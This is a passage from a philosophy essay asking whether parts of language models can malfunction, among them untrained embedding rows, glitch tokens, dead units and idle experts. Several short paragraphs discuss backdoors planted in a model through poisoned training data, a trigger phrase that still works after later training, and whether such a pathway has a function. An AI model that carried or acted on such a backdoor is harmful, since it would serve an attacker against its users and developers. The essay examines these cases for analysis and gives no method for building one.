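| Swampman's heart | no | yes | neither |
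| The row of an untrained token | no | no | neither |

On this argument, neither Swampman's heart nor the untrained row has a function, and for the same reason, but this is much harder to believe of the heart. The heart does everything that normally leads us to say that hearts are for pumping. It keeps its owner alive, and a surgeon would treat it like any other. We have no similar reason to think the row has a function, so it is easier to accept that it has none.

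When a model answers a simple request with nonsense, people may still feel that something is broken because they wanted something from the model. This is the exception Millikan made for an observer's interests. A padding row and the row of an untrained reserved token that the tokenizer accepts as typed text may both hold only random starting values. Nobody would call the padding row broken, and the token's row seems broken only when a user types the token and gets a strange reply, even though its values haven't changed.

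A defective Swampman is a harder test. Suppose the lightning had copied a man with a hole in the wall between his heart's chambers. Most people would probably say that the replica's heart is defective too, although on the selected-effect account it can't be malfunctioning. So people would probably resist the account's verdict on broken parts as well as working ones. But the replica's heart is close enough to a good heart that anyone who knows hearts can see what is wrong with it and what it would do after an operation. A token's row of random numbers has no such resemblance to a good row. Its values are no closer to the right ones for a username than to the right ones for a cooking term, and nothing in them indicates which kind of token the row is for.

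The Abkhaz row is more like the heart with the hole because it seems nearly right, and it is tempting to call it defective. Training probably did update this row, so the third premise may be false of it. In these examples, the temptation to speak of a malfunction is strongest where some history supports it.

### One unselected part in a selected whole

No part of Swampman's body has a selection history, whereas an untrained row sits in a model full of trained parts. A closer comparison would be lightning that replaces a single organ in an ordinary person.

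Suppose a chance event turns one of a person's kidneys into a lump of random tissue. The person now has a medical problem, but a doctor would be more likely to say that a kidney is missing than that the lump is malfunctioning. If the event instead produced a perfect kidney, it would be strange to deny that this kidney has the function of filtering blood, since the rest of the body depends on it to do that.

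A proposal by Hundertmark and colleagues could cover the second case. They define a part's "blueprint function" as the contribution it would make to the system's capacities if the system were fully functional and in its natural environment. Past selection determines what counts as fully functional and as the natural environment, but the part itself needs no history of selection. The perfect kidney could therefore have a blueprint function.

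Whether the untrained row has a function depends on how we describe the model's natural environment. If that environment is text like the training text, the token never occurs in it, so the row would contribute nothing even in a model that worked perfectly. If it includes requests to repeat any string the user types, a fully functional model would repeat this one, and the row would presumably help it do so. The row would then have a function that it can't perform, and the argument would fail at its second premise.

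The narrower description suits a model trained only to predict text. The broader one is more plausible for a model also trained to follow instructions, but even then no training example rewarded the model for handling this token. Hundertmark and colleagues had organisms in mind, and their short statement of the proposal doesn't settle how broadly to describe an environment when selection has operated in only a sample of its conditions.

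Even if the row itself can't malfunction, the trained parts around it can still fail to perform functions they really have. Training shaped the later layers to process rows like the ones they received. When a random row arrives, they may fail to do what they were selected for, even though nothing is wrong with them, much as healthy lungs fail under water. This is a mismatch, in which a sound part fails because its surroundings differ from those in which its function was selected. The successful swaps in Tang and colleagues' experiments fit this description.

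### Units that worked and then fell silent

A unit that was useful early in training and then stopped responding has a history of use, but an old one. Biologists call a part with a similar past a vestigial trait. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the example of the human appendix, which evolved because it housed bacteria that break down cellulose. Humans no longer need to digest cellulose. If past selection were enough to give a part a function, the appendix might still have the function of helping to digest cellulose, and would be failing at it in nearly everyone. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, raise the same problem with the wings of ostriches and the eyes of certain cavefish.

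Peter Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory (1994) counts only recent selection when assigning functions, as does Griffiths in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (1993). This avoids the conclusion that a cavefish's eyes are malfunctioning, because they no longer have a function to fail at.

It is hard to say what counts as recent. According to García-Valdecasas and Deacon, Griffiths suggested a period long enough that a trait would be expected to regress somewhat if it made no contribution to fitness. We can estimate such a period for a dead unit in a network. Its gradients are zero, so only weight decay shrinks its weights, as with an unused embedding row. Suppose a training run has the same settings as the earlier embedding example, with a constant learning rate and 100,000 steps. At the end of the run, a unit that fell silent at step 99,000 still has 97% of its weights' original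 size, and one that fell silent at step 5,000 has about 6%. By Griffiths's standard, the first unit has probably kept its function and is failing to perform it, while the second has lost its function. But if the developers use no weight decay, neither unit ever regresses. The unit that fell silent early would then keep its function permanently, so whether it can malfunction would depend on a setting unrelated to what it used to do.

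Why a unit went silent seems at least as important as how long it has been silent. In the worked example of a dying unit, one large step corrected the response to one input and also wiped out the response to another. If that other response had been helping the model, the unit stopped doing something training had just favoured, and it is fair to say it malfunctioned. In a different unit, training might lower the response over thousands of steps because the model predicts better without it. Training has then favoured the silence, and the unit has lost its old function rather than failed at it. Both units output zero in the finished model, but copies saved during training could distinguish them by showing how quickly the response disappeared and whether the model's predictions got better or worse as it did.

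A unit can also be silent without having lost its function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon mention the ability to digest lactose, which may go unused for many generations and still have a function on the selected-effect account because it was useful in the past. Similarly, any silent units in OPT that detect rare phrases would still have a function, and would be silent only because those phrases had not appeared in the input.

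Modern-history theories also have a problem with parts that still work. In *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, Schwartz argues that a trait may have an obvious function without having been recently selected for it, either because the population has no variants left to select between or because selection maintained the trait for some other effect. Similarly, an attention head that looks up the previous token may reach a good setting early in training, after which gradient steps hardly change it. The model still uses the head constantly, so it would be absurd to say that the head lost its function because it reached a good setting. Schwartz's alternative, in *The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function* (2002), suits this case better because the head has remained useful.

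Backdoors are a less clear case. Suppose an attacker trains one into a model, and developers then train the model for a long time on text that never contains the secret phrase that triggers it. Nothing has recently favoured the backdoor, and it hasn't been useful to anyone. On a modern-history theory, it has probably lost its function, like the cavefish's eyes. Yet if the later training left the pathway intact, the phrase will still produce the response the attacker wanted.

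## Whether these components have a relevant history after all

The argument that an untrained row can't malfunction depends on the claim that nothing ever selected this row, or earlier versions of it, for anything. That claim could be false in two ways. Training may be a kind of selection, and it may have acted on some rows that look untouched. Or a row may derive a function from whatever produced it, as Millikan allows for some new items.

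### Is gradient training a kind of selection?

Selection normally needs variants to choose between. A gradient step slightly changes a single set of weights, so there is no other version of a row at the same time for it to outlast.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that a trait's function is the activity that made it multiply or persist better than its alternatives within a population. This theory drops the requirement that things with functions reproduce, but still requires them to have rivals. Garson's main example comes from experiments on kittens in the 1960s. In a normal kitten, most neurons in one layer of the visual cortex respond to both eyes. When neuroscientists deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye, most of these neurons came to respond only to the open eye over the next few months, and they stayed that way even after the other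 eye could see again. Disuse can't explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept the normal arrangement. The connections from the open eye must have driven out the others. Garson concludes that the surviving connections have the function of carrying visual information, because that is why they survived.

Garson doesn't extend this to every change in the brain. Under Hebb's rule, the link between two neurons gets stronger when one often activates the other. This can happen without competition, and Garson thinks it creates no new functions, although it may amplify existing ones. A gradient step seems to belong with Hebb's rule, since it also changes a link's strength without removing a rival.

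The best argument for counting gradient training as selection uses Garson's own reasoning. He thinks natural selection gives traits functions because it meets three requirements, and that other processes should count too if they meet them. First, natural selection separates functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing is a function. Second, it lets us explain why a trait exists by what the trait does. Third, it allows a trait to have a function it can't perform.

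Training seems to meet all three requirements. The embedding row for "Monday", for example, has its present values because similar values helped later layers predict what follows "Monday", and gradient steps moved the row towards them. The row also takes up memory, but no gradient step depended on that. If someone corrupts the row after training, we can still tell from its history what it was for. Hebb's rule does worse on the second requirement, because it strengthens a link whether or not the result was useful, whereas a gradient step depends on the model's error.

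Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use a similar idea to argue that some of a language model's internal states can be about things in the world. They draw on theories in which brain states get their functions from selection or learning, and think training can play the same role. In a later summary, they are most confident about fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot helpful and accurate. They argue that states that help the model give true answers persist through this training because they do so. They are more tentative about text prediction alone. Their best example is a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game, which may come to track the position on the board. The summary explains a state's persistence by its usefulness and doesn't mention rivals.

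The main problem with treating slope-following as selection, though, is that it is very common in nature. A ball rolls into a valley because each small movement takes it lower. Its final position depends on the effects of its earlier movements, but being low isn't its function, and a ball stuck on a ledge hasn't malfunctioned. A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary raised a related worry, asking how tuning a model differs from tuning the settings of a simple controller, such as one that holds an oven at a set temperature. It isn't absurd to say that a controller's setting has a function, but that function seems to come from the people who want a steady temperature. Perhaps a trained weight's function comes from its developers in the same way.

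### Parts of a network that do compete

A model's probabilities for the next token add up to 1, so one token can gain only if others lose. In plain gradient descent, the pushes on the output rows balance exactly. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens and C is the correct one:

| Token | Probability before the step | Change to the output row, in units of η · h |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.3 |
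| C | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.1 |

C's row moves towards the model's vector h by exactly as much as the other three together move away.

This comes close to what Garson now requires of a population. Critics had pointed out that when waves grind a pile of rocks together, the harder rocks help wear down the softer ones and outlast them. On his earlier definition, hardness might have a function. He now says the members of a population must be of the same type and affect each other's prospects by using common resources. Rocks in a pile don't use up a common resource, but output rows share a fixed total of probability.

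The match isn't perfect, because training never deletes an output row. It keeps or removes tendencies, such as giving "Monday" a high score after "see you on". Garson suggests that his theory may cover such tendencies, since an animal that learns by trial and error keeps some behavioural dispositions and loses others. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which compete for tokens, are another good candidate.

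Developers also select in the ordinary sense when they train several versions of a model and keep the best. But the versions usually share a vocabulary and training text, so the same tokens go unused in each. Tests rarely involve those tokens, so choosing between the versions is unlikely to give the tokens' rows a function.

Whether training counts as selection therefore depends on the component. A strict selected-effect theorist could accept that training selects output rows and experts, because they compete for something limited. It is harder to find a rival for an ordinary embedding row, even one that training has updated millions of times. But it is hard to believe that the row for "Monday" has no function, so a strict theorist needs some other source for that function.

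The kitten experiments also help distinguish the two rows of an absent token in an untied model. The output row resembles the connections from the deprived eye, because training lowered the token's score whenever another token was correct. The embedding row was never used, and it has no function under Garson's theory.

### What training shaped the output row to do

If competition between output rows is selection, then an absent token's output row does have a history, though one in which it always lost. One might object that training selected the correct tokens' rows for making the right predictions, and that the absent token's low score is a by-product.

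The mathematics doesn't support this objection. To a first approximation, a small gradient step lowers the loss through the absent token's row alone by

η · p² · ‖h‖²

where p is the probability the model gave to that token. So the row changed because lowering its score helped. By contrast, the output rows of unused tokens also come to resemble each other, but no step happened because of the resemblance. It is a by-product, like a nose's ability to hold up glasses.

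However, a single row has a tiny effect. With p at 1 in 200,000, the reduction is about one forty-billionth of what the correct token's row contributes when the model also gave that token a low probability. Many unused rows together have a larger effect. If the 936 or so short rows in gpt-oss had each kept the same probability as every other token, they would have held about 0.47% of the total and added about 0.0047 to the loss on every prediction. A theorist who requires selection to have had a strong influence could still deny that any one of these rows has a function. On Griffiths's weaker definition, a small positive effect might be enough.

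Suppose the row does have a function. Because the token was never correct in training, that function can be described equally well as suppressing the token whenever another token is correct or as suppressing it always. The two descriptions differ only when the token would be correct, such as when a user asks the model to repeat it.

On the broad description, the row does its job when the model fails to produce the token. On the narrow one, the request falls outside its job, and the low score there is a side effect. The narrow description seems more accurate, because every push depended on some other token being correct. But the effect carries over to new situations. If h′ is the model's vector when the user makes the request, then earlier steps of plain gradient descent have changed the token's score by

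−η · Σ p(τ) · (h(τ) · h′)

So the score is lower when h′ resembles the vectors the model produced in training. On either description, the output row isn't malfunctioning when the model fails to repeat the token.

Jamba's start-of-text marker shows that whether a low score counts as a malfunction depends heavily on what people want. The model hardly ever predicts the marker, which is appropriate because a reply shouldn't contain the start of a new document. Training pushed down the marker's row just as it did the row of a username absent from the training data. Only the username's low score looks like a fault, because a user might reasonably ask the model to write the username.

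Tied tables complicate this, because the same row also serves as the token's input. In an ordinary tied row, the input and output roles may conflict. The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg objected that Garson's theory can give one trait conflicting functions. Garson accepts this consequence and replies that the traditional theory has it too. For instance, sexual aggression in water striders may help individuals while harming their group. A tied row for an absent token has no such conflict, because training shaped it only for output. When the row is used as an input and disrupts processing in the later layers, it is failing at a role for which training never selected it.

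### How a new item can inherit a function

Millikan's theory offers another way to find a relevant history for these components. She starts from "reproductively established families", whose members exist through copying. Hearts form a higher-order family because a child's heart is built by copies of the parents' genes rather than copied directly from a parent's heart. An item has a direct proper function if selection favoured earlier members of its family for some effect.

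Some of these functions are relational. Millikan's example is the mechanism that rearranges pigment in a chameleon's skin. Its function is to match the skin to whatever the chameleon is sitting on, which is called the adaptor. On a green and brown background, the mechanism acquires the adapted function of making a green and brown pattern, even if no chameleon has ever needed that exact pattern before. The pattern then has the derived function of hiding the chameleon from predators.

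Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends this scheme and gives three conditions for a derived function. The producer must have the function of making such an item and the function of achieving some further effect. It must achieve the effect by first making the item. And the item must have come about in roughly the way the producer made such items in past successes. The scheme also fits bees, which dance to tell other bees where nectar is, and it seems to fit training:

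| | Chameleon | Bee | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational function | match the background | make a dance that fits the location of nectar | make a row that fits a token's use in text |
| Adaptor | a green and brown background | nectar to the southeast | the occurrences of one token |
| Product | a green and brown pattern | a particular dance | that token's embedding row |
| Derived function of the product | hide the chameleon | send other bees southeast | help later layers respond to that token |

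Garson calls this way of arriving at new functions "somewhat convoluted" and would rather let selection within the brain create them directly. Roloff replies that adapted and derived functions are only more specific descriptions of relational ones. Saying that the mechanism should now make green just means that it should match its background and that the background is green. The new functions can also be more than small variations on old ones. A mechanism that forms concepts of whatever a person encounters can produce a concept of democracy, whose derived function is to collect and store information about democracies, although democracies played no part in human evolution.

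If Roloff is right, a trained row can have a function even if no gradient step selects anything. The philosopher Brandon Conley similarly argues that connections in the brain, which don't reproduce, can derive functions from the mechanism that prunes them. The training process needs a function of its own to pass on, and that function has at least two possible sources. Engineers copy and reuse training code because it produced good models before, so the code has a selection history. Hundertmark and colleagues argue that artefacts can also get functions from their designers, who may choose a part for a purpose or confer a derived function on it through their intentions.

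### What row 40,000 is for

Suppose row 40,000 of a separate embedding table belongs to a token that never occurred in the training text. The software created the row for that token, and the training process has the function of making rows that fit their tokens. These facts seem to imply that the row has the function of carrying information about token 40,000 and fails to do so.

But the row doesn't seem to meet Roloff's conditions. The mechanism in a chameleon's skin acquires the function of making green only when the chameleon is on something green. Likewise, a bee that has found no nectar has no location to report, so if it twitches by accident, the twitch doesn't have the function of sending other bees southeast. Training had no occurrences of token 40,000 to adapt to, so training never acquired the function of producing a row for that token's use.

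Training can respond to a token's use only through text that contains it, so it doesn't help to reply that the adaptor is the token itself, which exists as soon as the developers fix the vocabulary. The third condition, which requires only a rough approximation to the normal process, is also a problem. Millikan doesn't say how rough the approximation can be, but this row received none of the usual corrections, so even a generous reading probably excludes it.

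A row's place in the table is distinct from the numbers stored there. The place for row 40,000 has a function, because designers built the table so that the model would look up that row whenever token 40,000 occurs. A letterbox for an empty flat isn't broken just because nobody has sent a letter, and likewise the place for an untrained row still performs its function by returning the stored numbers, even though those numbers aren't useful.

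Designers also have different purposes for different unused rows. A padding row serves its purpose just by being there, and a reserved row is available for later training. The best candidate for an unfulfilled purpose is the row for a username such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", since developers presumably want a model to handle every string that users can type. But the algorithm added the username because it was frequent, and nobody chose it for a purpose of its own.

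An under-trained row is a better candidate for malfunction. The Abkhaz token that GPT-5 couldn't repeat probably occurred a few times in training, so the training process had some data to adapt its row to and began doing so in the normal way. Roloff insists that badly made products keep their derived functions. Otherwise there could be no false beliefs, because a false belief is a product of belief-forming mechanisms that wasn't produced in the fully normal way. The Abkhaz row could therefore have the function of carrying information about its word but be unable to perform it.

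A training process with too few examples can produce a bad row without malfunctioning, just as, in Roloff's example, a coffee machine with no coffee in it fails to make coffee without being broken. Whether this row fails at its function depends on whether that function includes spelling as well as meaning. The function plausibly includes spelling if developers also trained the model to repeat and spell whatever users type.

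Roloff's account of drugs may also apply to backdoors. The brain's reward system normally strengthens connections that led to something rewarding. Drugs such as nicotine trigger the same chemical signal without the normal reward. Garson and Papineau argue that the strengthened connections then acquire the new function of making the person seek the drug. Roloff argues that the connections can still derive functions from the normal reward system, and doesn't rule out that they also have the new one. An attacker who adds poisoned examples to the training data uses the developers' training process in a similar way. The resulting pathway may derive the function of serving the developers' aims, and also have the function of giving the attacker's response. If so, when it gives that response, it malfunctions with respect to the first function while performing the second.

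### Can a defective item belong to the kind?

This assumes that a defective item can still belong to a kind with a function. The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies denies this. In *Malfunction Defended*, Sullivan-Bissett (2017) illustrates Davies's objection with peppered moths near Manchester. Before 1850, pale wings hid the moths on tree trunks covered in lichen. After soot killed the lichen, dark wings hid them better, and dark moths rose from about 1% of the population to about 99%.

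Selection favoured dark wings specifically, so a pale wing is a different variant rather than a malfunctioning dark wing. Davies thinks the same holds for every function that comes from selection. If a kind such as hearts includes only items with the property that selection favoured, an organ that can't pump isn't a heart and has no function to fail at. If the kind includes every variant, a theory that bases functions on selection wrongly gives them to variants that selection didn't favour. Either way, the theory can't allow for malfunction, although its supporters often say that doing so is its main advantage.

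Sullivan-Bissett first narrows the objection to items that were defective from the start. The objection may show that an item needs the successful property to join the kind, but not that the item must keep it, so a heart that once pumped and was then damaged can still malfunction. Losing an ability isn't always a malfunction, though. Adults lose the instinct to suckle, for example, but nothing has gone wrong with them.

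For items defective from the start, Sullivan-Bissett proposes two conditions. An item belongs to a functional kind, and has its function, if and only if

- (a) it has one of a set of structural properties that working and defective members share; and
- (b) it stands in a causal, historical relation to an earlier item that had one of those properties, could perform the function, and was selected for doing so.

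Condition (a) excludes tissue so malformed that it isn't a heart at all. Condition (b) excludes Swampman's heart and the first instance of a new trait. The hearts of people with Holt-Oram syndrome, which is caused by a mutation in a single gene, fall between these extremes. They often have a hole in the wall between the left and right sides, but they still pump, though less well. Sullivan-Bissett counts them as malfunctioning hearts because the genes built them by a process close enough to the normal one. She gives no exact limit for "close enough" and accepts some vagueness here.

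An untrained embedding row may pass condition (b). Developers gave the model an embedding table because the tables of earlier models worked, so the row has successful predecessors. One predecessor of GPT-J's row for " SolidGoldMagikarp" is GPT-2's row for the same token, and GPT-2 passed Land and Bartolo's test on that token. But GPT-J didn't copy GPT-2's rows, so only the vocabulary and the general design link the two rows.

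Condition (a) is harder to satisfy. If having the right number of entries were enough, every row would pass, including padding. The structure that matters must be in the values, because the later layers respond to those. An untrained row's values are random, so it is more like the malformed tissue than the heart with a hole. The philosopher Carolyn Price would give more weight to similarity in how things were produced than to similarity in the products. Her approach gives the same answer, because training did not produce the row's values.

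A dead unit that was silent from the start has a weaker claim to a function than an untrained row, because the row at least has a token attached to it, while nothing determines what the unit should respond to until training begins. But if a unit was useful until one large training step silenced it, its own earlier state can serve as the successful predecessor in condition (b). Its weights may still be close to a working arrangement, so raising its bias might be enough to make it respond again. Such a unit is a working part that was damaged, and Davies's objection, once narrowed, doesn't apply to it.

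A backup head in GPT-2 small has an ordinary history. It copies names in other text, so it passes both conditions for that function and would malfunction if it lost the ability. It is less clear whether the head also has the function of replacing a removed head. Condition (b) requires that training selected it, or an earlier state of it, for doing this, and there is no direct evidence that training did.

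| Component and possible function | Condition (a) | Condition (b) | Could it malfunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained embedding row: carry information about its token | no | perhaps, through earlier models | no |
| Unit silent from the start: respond to some feature | doubtful | no, since it has no particular job | no |
| Unit silenced by one large step: its earlier response | yes, if the damage is slight | yes | yes |
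| Backup head: copy names | yes | yes | yes |
| Backup head: replace a removed head | yes | unknown | unknown |

These verdicts assume that training can select, or at least pass functions on. Even if it can, a component's failure may be only a mismatch with its conditions, not a malfunction. According to Sullivan-Bissett, Millikan now doubts that true malfunction is common, because most items that fail are in abnormal conditions.

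## Standards that do not depend on the component's own history

A selected-effect theorist finds no malfunction in an untrained embedding row because the row has no history that could have given it a function. But the standard for a part might instead come from what such parts contribute to a model now, what the model's makers intended, the conditions in which the model's other parts work, or the whole model's task.

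### What a part contributes now

On Cummins's account, a part's function is a capacity that helps explain what the whole system can do. An untrained row can't help a model repeat its token, so it has no such function to fail at. The same goes for an expert that the router never picks, and for a unit that would output zero on any input the model could receive. But a unit that has only been silent so far has a function if it can detect a rare phrase, even if that phrase never appeared in the test text.

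A row that disrupts the output is a harder case. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT replied "distribute", and a researcher might want to explain that reply. Cummins's definition doesn't require the capacity being explained to be a good one, so the row could have the function of making the model produce "distribute", and it would be performing that function perfectly. Piccinini's *Function Drives Structural Development* raises a similar problem with skin grafts. The body connects the graft's blood vessels to those around it, which restores circulation but can also raise the blood pressure too far. On the causal-role account, the excess pressure is just another causal role, although the body acts to correct it.

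A defender of the account can reply that the row's particular values probably explain the word "distribute" but not the failure itself, since almost any random values would have led to some wrong reply. So the row may have a role in producing that word, but it has no role of its own in the failure, which only required the later layers to receive unfamiliar input.

The standard objection to Cummins is still that his account leaves no room for malfunction. Brandon Conley, whose work Dong and Piccinini endorse, replies that critics overlook the conditions under which a part can do something. A failing heart can't pump efficiently unaided, but it may be able to with medication. The circulation depends on the failing heart just as it would on a healthy one, so if the heart needs medication to work well, the circulation does too. On his view, the failing heart therefore keeps its function and malfunctions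 because it needs help that a normal heart doesn't.

Conley's proposal works well for a damaged unit. In the worked example of a dying unit, one large step lowered the sum for the second input to −1. Raising the bias by 1.5 would bring the sum to 0.5. If later layers could still use the signal, the model would regain whatever the unit's response had contributed.

An untrained row would also do its job if someone replaced all its numbers with good ones, but so would a padding row. If complete replacement counts as help, then any part can do any job, and every part that isn't doing a given job is malfunctioning at it. Conley could reply that a part has a function only if the system depends on it in the right way, but an untrained row meets that condition whenever a user types its token. It seems better to limit the proposal to parts that already supply most of what the job needs.

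### What people want from the model

On Dong and Piccinini's goal-contribution account, functions are regular contributions to an organism's goals. *Functional Mechanisms* includes any goal that an organism pursues, not only biological ones. The parts of a language model can therefore have functions by contributing to its users' goals, even if the model has no goals of its own. A part malfunctions if it performs its function at less than an adequate rate in a situation that calls for it, unless a more urgent function takes priority.

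On this account, functions belong to types of part, and embedding rows as a type regularly help people get what they want. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, about 91% of the vocabulary passed Tang and colleagues' repetition test. When a user asks the model to repeat an untrained token, the row should, in that situation, carry information about the token, but it carries none. So the row malfunctions, even though it has no history of use and can't do the job.

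This verdict depends on which type the row belongs to. Rows for tokens that never occurred in training also form a type, and since they regularly contribute nothing, they have no function they could fail to perform. A supporter of the account can answer that a type must group parts by their place in the system rather than by their success. Otherwise diseased hearts could form their own type, and none of them would malfunction. "Rows that the tokenizer can select when someone types ordinary text" is a suitable type, since it includes the row for a username but excludes padding rows.

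Whether a rate is adequate depends on the goal. Tang and colleagues' repairs rarely changed the answers to ordinary test questions, but they helped a lot when a task depended on the exact string. So the same kind of row can perform its function when a user asks a question about a text but malfunction when the user wants the text copied.

The account is harder to apply to a dead unit. An embedding row should contribute whenever its token occurs, but nothing in the finished model indicates when a dead unit should respond, and most units should be silent most of the time. A researcher could raise the unit's bias and see whether the model's predictions improve, but an improvement would show only that the unit could be useful, not that it was failing to perform a function it already had. The unit's earlier response might settle this, but it can't be used as evidence in a theory that leaves out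 history.

An unused expert raises a problem that the philosopher Elselijn Kingma found in earlier versions of the account. A stomach that contains food may not be digesting it because its owner is exercising hard or because a poison has paralysed it. The stomach contributes equally little to its owner's goals in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. In *Teleological Functions*, Piccinini replies that an organism has limited resources. During exercise, blood goes to the muscles instead of the stomach, so the pause in digestion serves a more urgent need, whereas the poisoned stomach's inactivity serves no other need.

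This reply also distinguishes two kinds of idle expert. Running only a few experts for each token saves computation, so leaving the rest idle is a trade-off, like the pause in digestion. But if the router always picks the same few, the permanent idleness of the others saves no extra computation, because the model would run just as many experts at a time if the router varied its choice. Something is then wrong, but the fault seems to lie with the router. An expert that never receives a token isn't malfunctioning, just as a stomach that never receives food isn't malfunctioning when it digests nothing.

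### What the makers intended

A language model is also an artefact, and artefacts normally get their functions from the people who make or use them. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero 2015) distinguishes two ways in which an artefact can malfunction. It *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of things of its type, as a cracked windscreen wiper does when it leaves streaks. It *misfunctions* if it can do its job but also has an unwanted effect that comparable things don't have. The paper's example is a camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn its user.

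They argue that software can't dysfunction. All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so no copy can be worse than the others unless the hardware fails. Suppose a programmer wants a program to multiply two numbers but writes it so that it adds them. Every copy then reliably adds. The programmer made an error, but none of the copies is malfunctioning.

The argument also applies to copies of a language model. Every copy of gpt-oss has the same weights, and therefore the same untrained rows. But the rows within one copy differ, so one can compare an untrained row with normal ones. Floridi and colleagues also accept that an artefact can contain a dysfunctioning part, such as a seal in a water heater that leaks carbon monoxide. A row might therefore dysfunction by their definition even if the model, as software, can't.

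Whether it does depends on what one can justifiably expect of the row, and the makers' intentions differ from one kind of vocabulary entry to another:

| Vocabulary entry | What the makers intended | Does its row fall short? |
|---|---|---|
| Padding row | fill up the table | no |
| Reserved token | keep a place for later training | no |
| Byte that valid text can't contain | complete the set of 256 | no |
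| Emoji token that the tokenizer never produces | represent the emoji | the tokenizer fails first |
| Username such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" | none for this entry, but the model should handle any text | arguably |

Only the username is a difficult case. The strongest objection to calling its row dysfunctional is that someone can want the model to handle any text without being justified in expecting it to. As Floridi and colleagues point out, a badly designed pen writes as well as one can expect of its design, so it isn't dysfunctioning. A developer who knew that the training text left out a username would have no good reason to expect its row to work, but a user who knows nothing about the training text has better grounds for expecting it to, because nearly every other word works.

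Developers' intentions give even less support for calling a dead unit dysfunctional. Developers choose how many units a layer has, but they don't assign a job to each one and can't justifiably expect every unit to become useful. Developers do want every expert to receive tokens, so they add a balancing loss. If an expert receives none, the training process didn't achieve what they intended, but the expert itself isn't necessarily defective.

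### Software that nobody wrote

The claim that software can't dysfunction assumes that people wrote its instructions. Floridi and colleagues describe how a program is written, using a short factorial program as an example. Someone specifies the result, defines a suitable function, designs an algorithm and writes it in a programming language. If the program gives wrong answers on sound hardware, someone made an error at one of these steps.

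Developers write a language model's training program and choose the data, and the program produces the weights. Floridi and colleagues might compare the training program to a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. When a compiler turns correct code into faulty instructions, they blame the compiler. But developers can test a compiler's output by checking whether it computes what the original code specifies. They have no such specification for an embedding row. They can check how a model behaves with a token, but no document lists the numbers that the token's row should contain.

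Without a specification, one could say that the design of the weights is whatever they compute, just as the faulty program's function is addition. The weights would then satisfy their design whatever they did, so the claim that they can't malfunction would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing about models from it.

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, argue that even ordinary software can malfunction. In their view, the opposing claim falsely assumes that engineers completely control what a machine does through the software, and that software is a self-contained unit. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault, and many people and processes are involved in making and running it. As a result, its performance can vary even when the hardware works and nobody has made a design error.

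Both points apply more strongly to learned weights. No engineer chose the values that made ChatGPT output "distribute". The trouble with " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J came from combining one developer's tokenizer with another's training text, and neither was faulty on its own. One could still call the combination a design error. De Haas and Houkes's objection only removes a reason to think that software can never malfunction. It doesn't show that an untrained row is malfunctioning, because the row would need to have a function first.

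The idea of misfunction is more useful here, at least for the design as a whole. Floridi and colleagues allow that a software design can misfunction compared with another design for the same purpose. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user types in a left-to-right language, switches to a right-to-left one and then indents the text to the right. Few users would ever do this, but the restart would count as a misfunction if a comparable word processor didn't do the same. Similarly, a model that replies to a glitch token with an insult works well in general but has an unwanted effect that a rare input triggers.

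Floridi and colleagues count a bad effect as a misfunction only if makers could avoid it without extraordinary effort or a great loss of usefulness. For example, they don't count a petrol car's pollution as a misfunction while there is no comparable car that doesn't pollute, though this may change as cleaner cars become widely available. By this test, many junk tokens have become misfunctions of the design, because the improved merge rule that Chizhov and colleagues tested avoids most of them. The fragments that the method still needs are more like the petrol car's pollution, so they would not count as misfunctions.

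### Sound parts in unfamiliar conditions

It may instead be that nothing in the model is defective, and the failure is a mismatch between sound later layers and an unfamiliar embedding row. Similarly, a male glow-worm with healthy eyes may never find a female by her light in a brightly lit city. This standard still depends on selection, but it uses the history of the later layers rather than that of the untrained row.

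A mismatch between a mechanism and its environment isn't always bad. Mice with a mechanism for escaping from cats can't use it where there are no cats, but they are better off there. Likewise, if a backdoor's secret phrase never appears in the input, the backdoor can't produce the response that the attacker trained into the model, and everyone except the attacker is better off.

The idea also helps distinguish two ways a unit can fall silent. In the worked example, a bad step changed the unit's own weights, which is a kind of damage. Before that step, the unit has weights (2, −1) and no bias, so it outputs 3 for the input (2, 1). If training instead changes an earlier layer so that this input arrives as (1, 3), the sum becomes −1 and the unit outputs zero. This silence is a mismatch, because the unit's own weights have not changed.

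An expert can also be mismatched if it receives a prompt in a language it has hardly ever handled. An expert that never received a token in training has no selected effect, so its surroundings cannot prevent one. If the router later sends it a token, the mismatch is in the layers after it, which receive an unfamiliar output.

The repair experiments give only limited support to the mismatch reading of untrained tokens. When Tang and colleagues gave the later layers familiar tokens, those layers usually did the task, as sound parts would. But most of the tokens they tried to repair had probably had some training, so the repair could have failed on every untrained token without changing the success rate much. A direct test would measure the success rate separately for tokens known to be missing from the training text.

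Even a high success rate for those tokens would leave the serious objection that the row feeding the later layers can be defective while those layers are sound. Similarly, if diseased lungs supply the heart with blood that is low in oxygen, the heart may work badly in conditions it isn't suited to. The heart's failure is then a mismatch with its conditions, but the lungs are still diseased.

A defender of the mismatch reading can reply that random numbers aren't defective in themselves. If developers froze an untrained row at its random values and then trained the later layers on text containing its token, those layers could probably learn to use the row, because they mainly need a vector they can tell apart from the others. The same numbers would then work, so the original fault would lie in the fit between the row and the layers. This reply doesn't cover untrained rows that are identical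 to one another. In MiniCPM5-2B, unused embedding rows are typically all zeros, so later layers couldn't learn from them alone which token the user had typed.

### A mistake by the whole model

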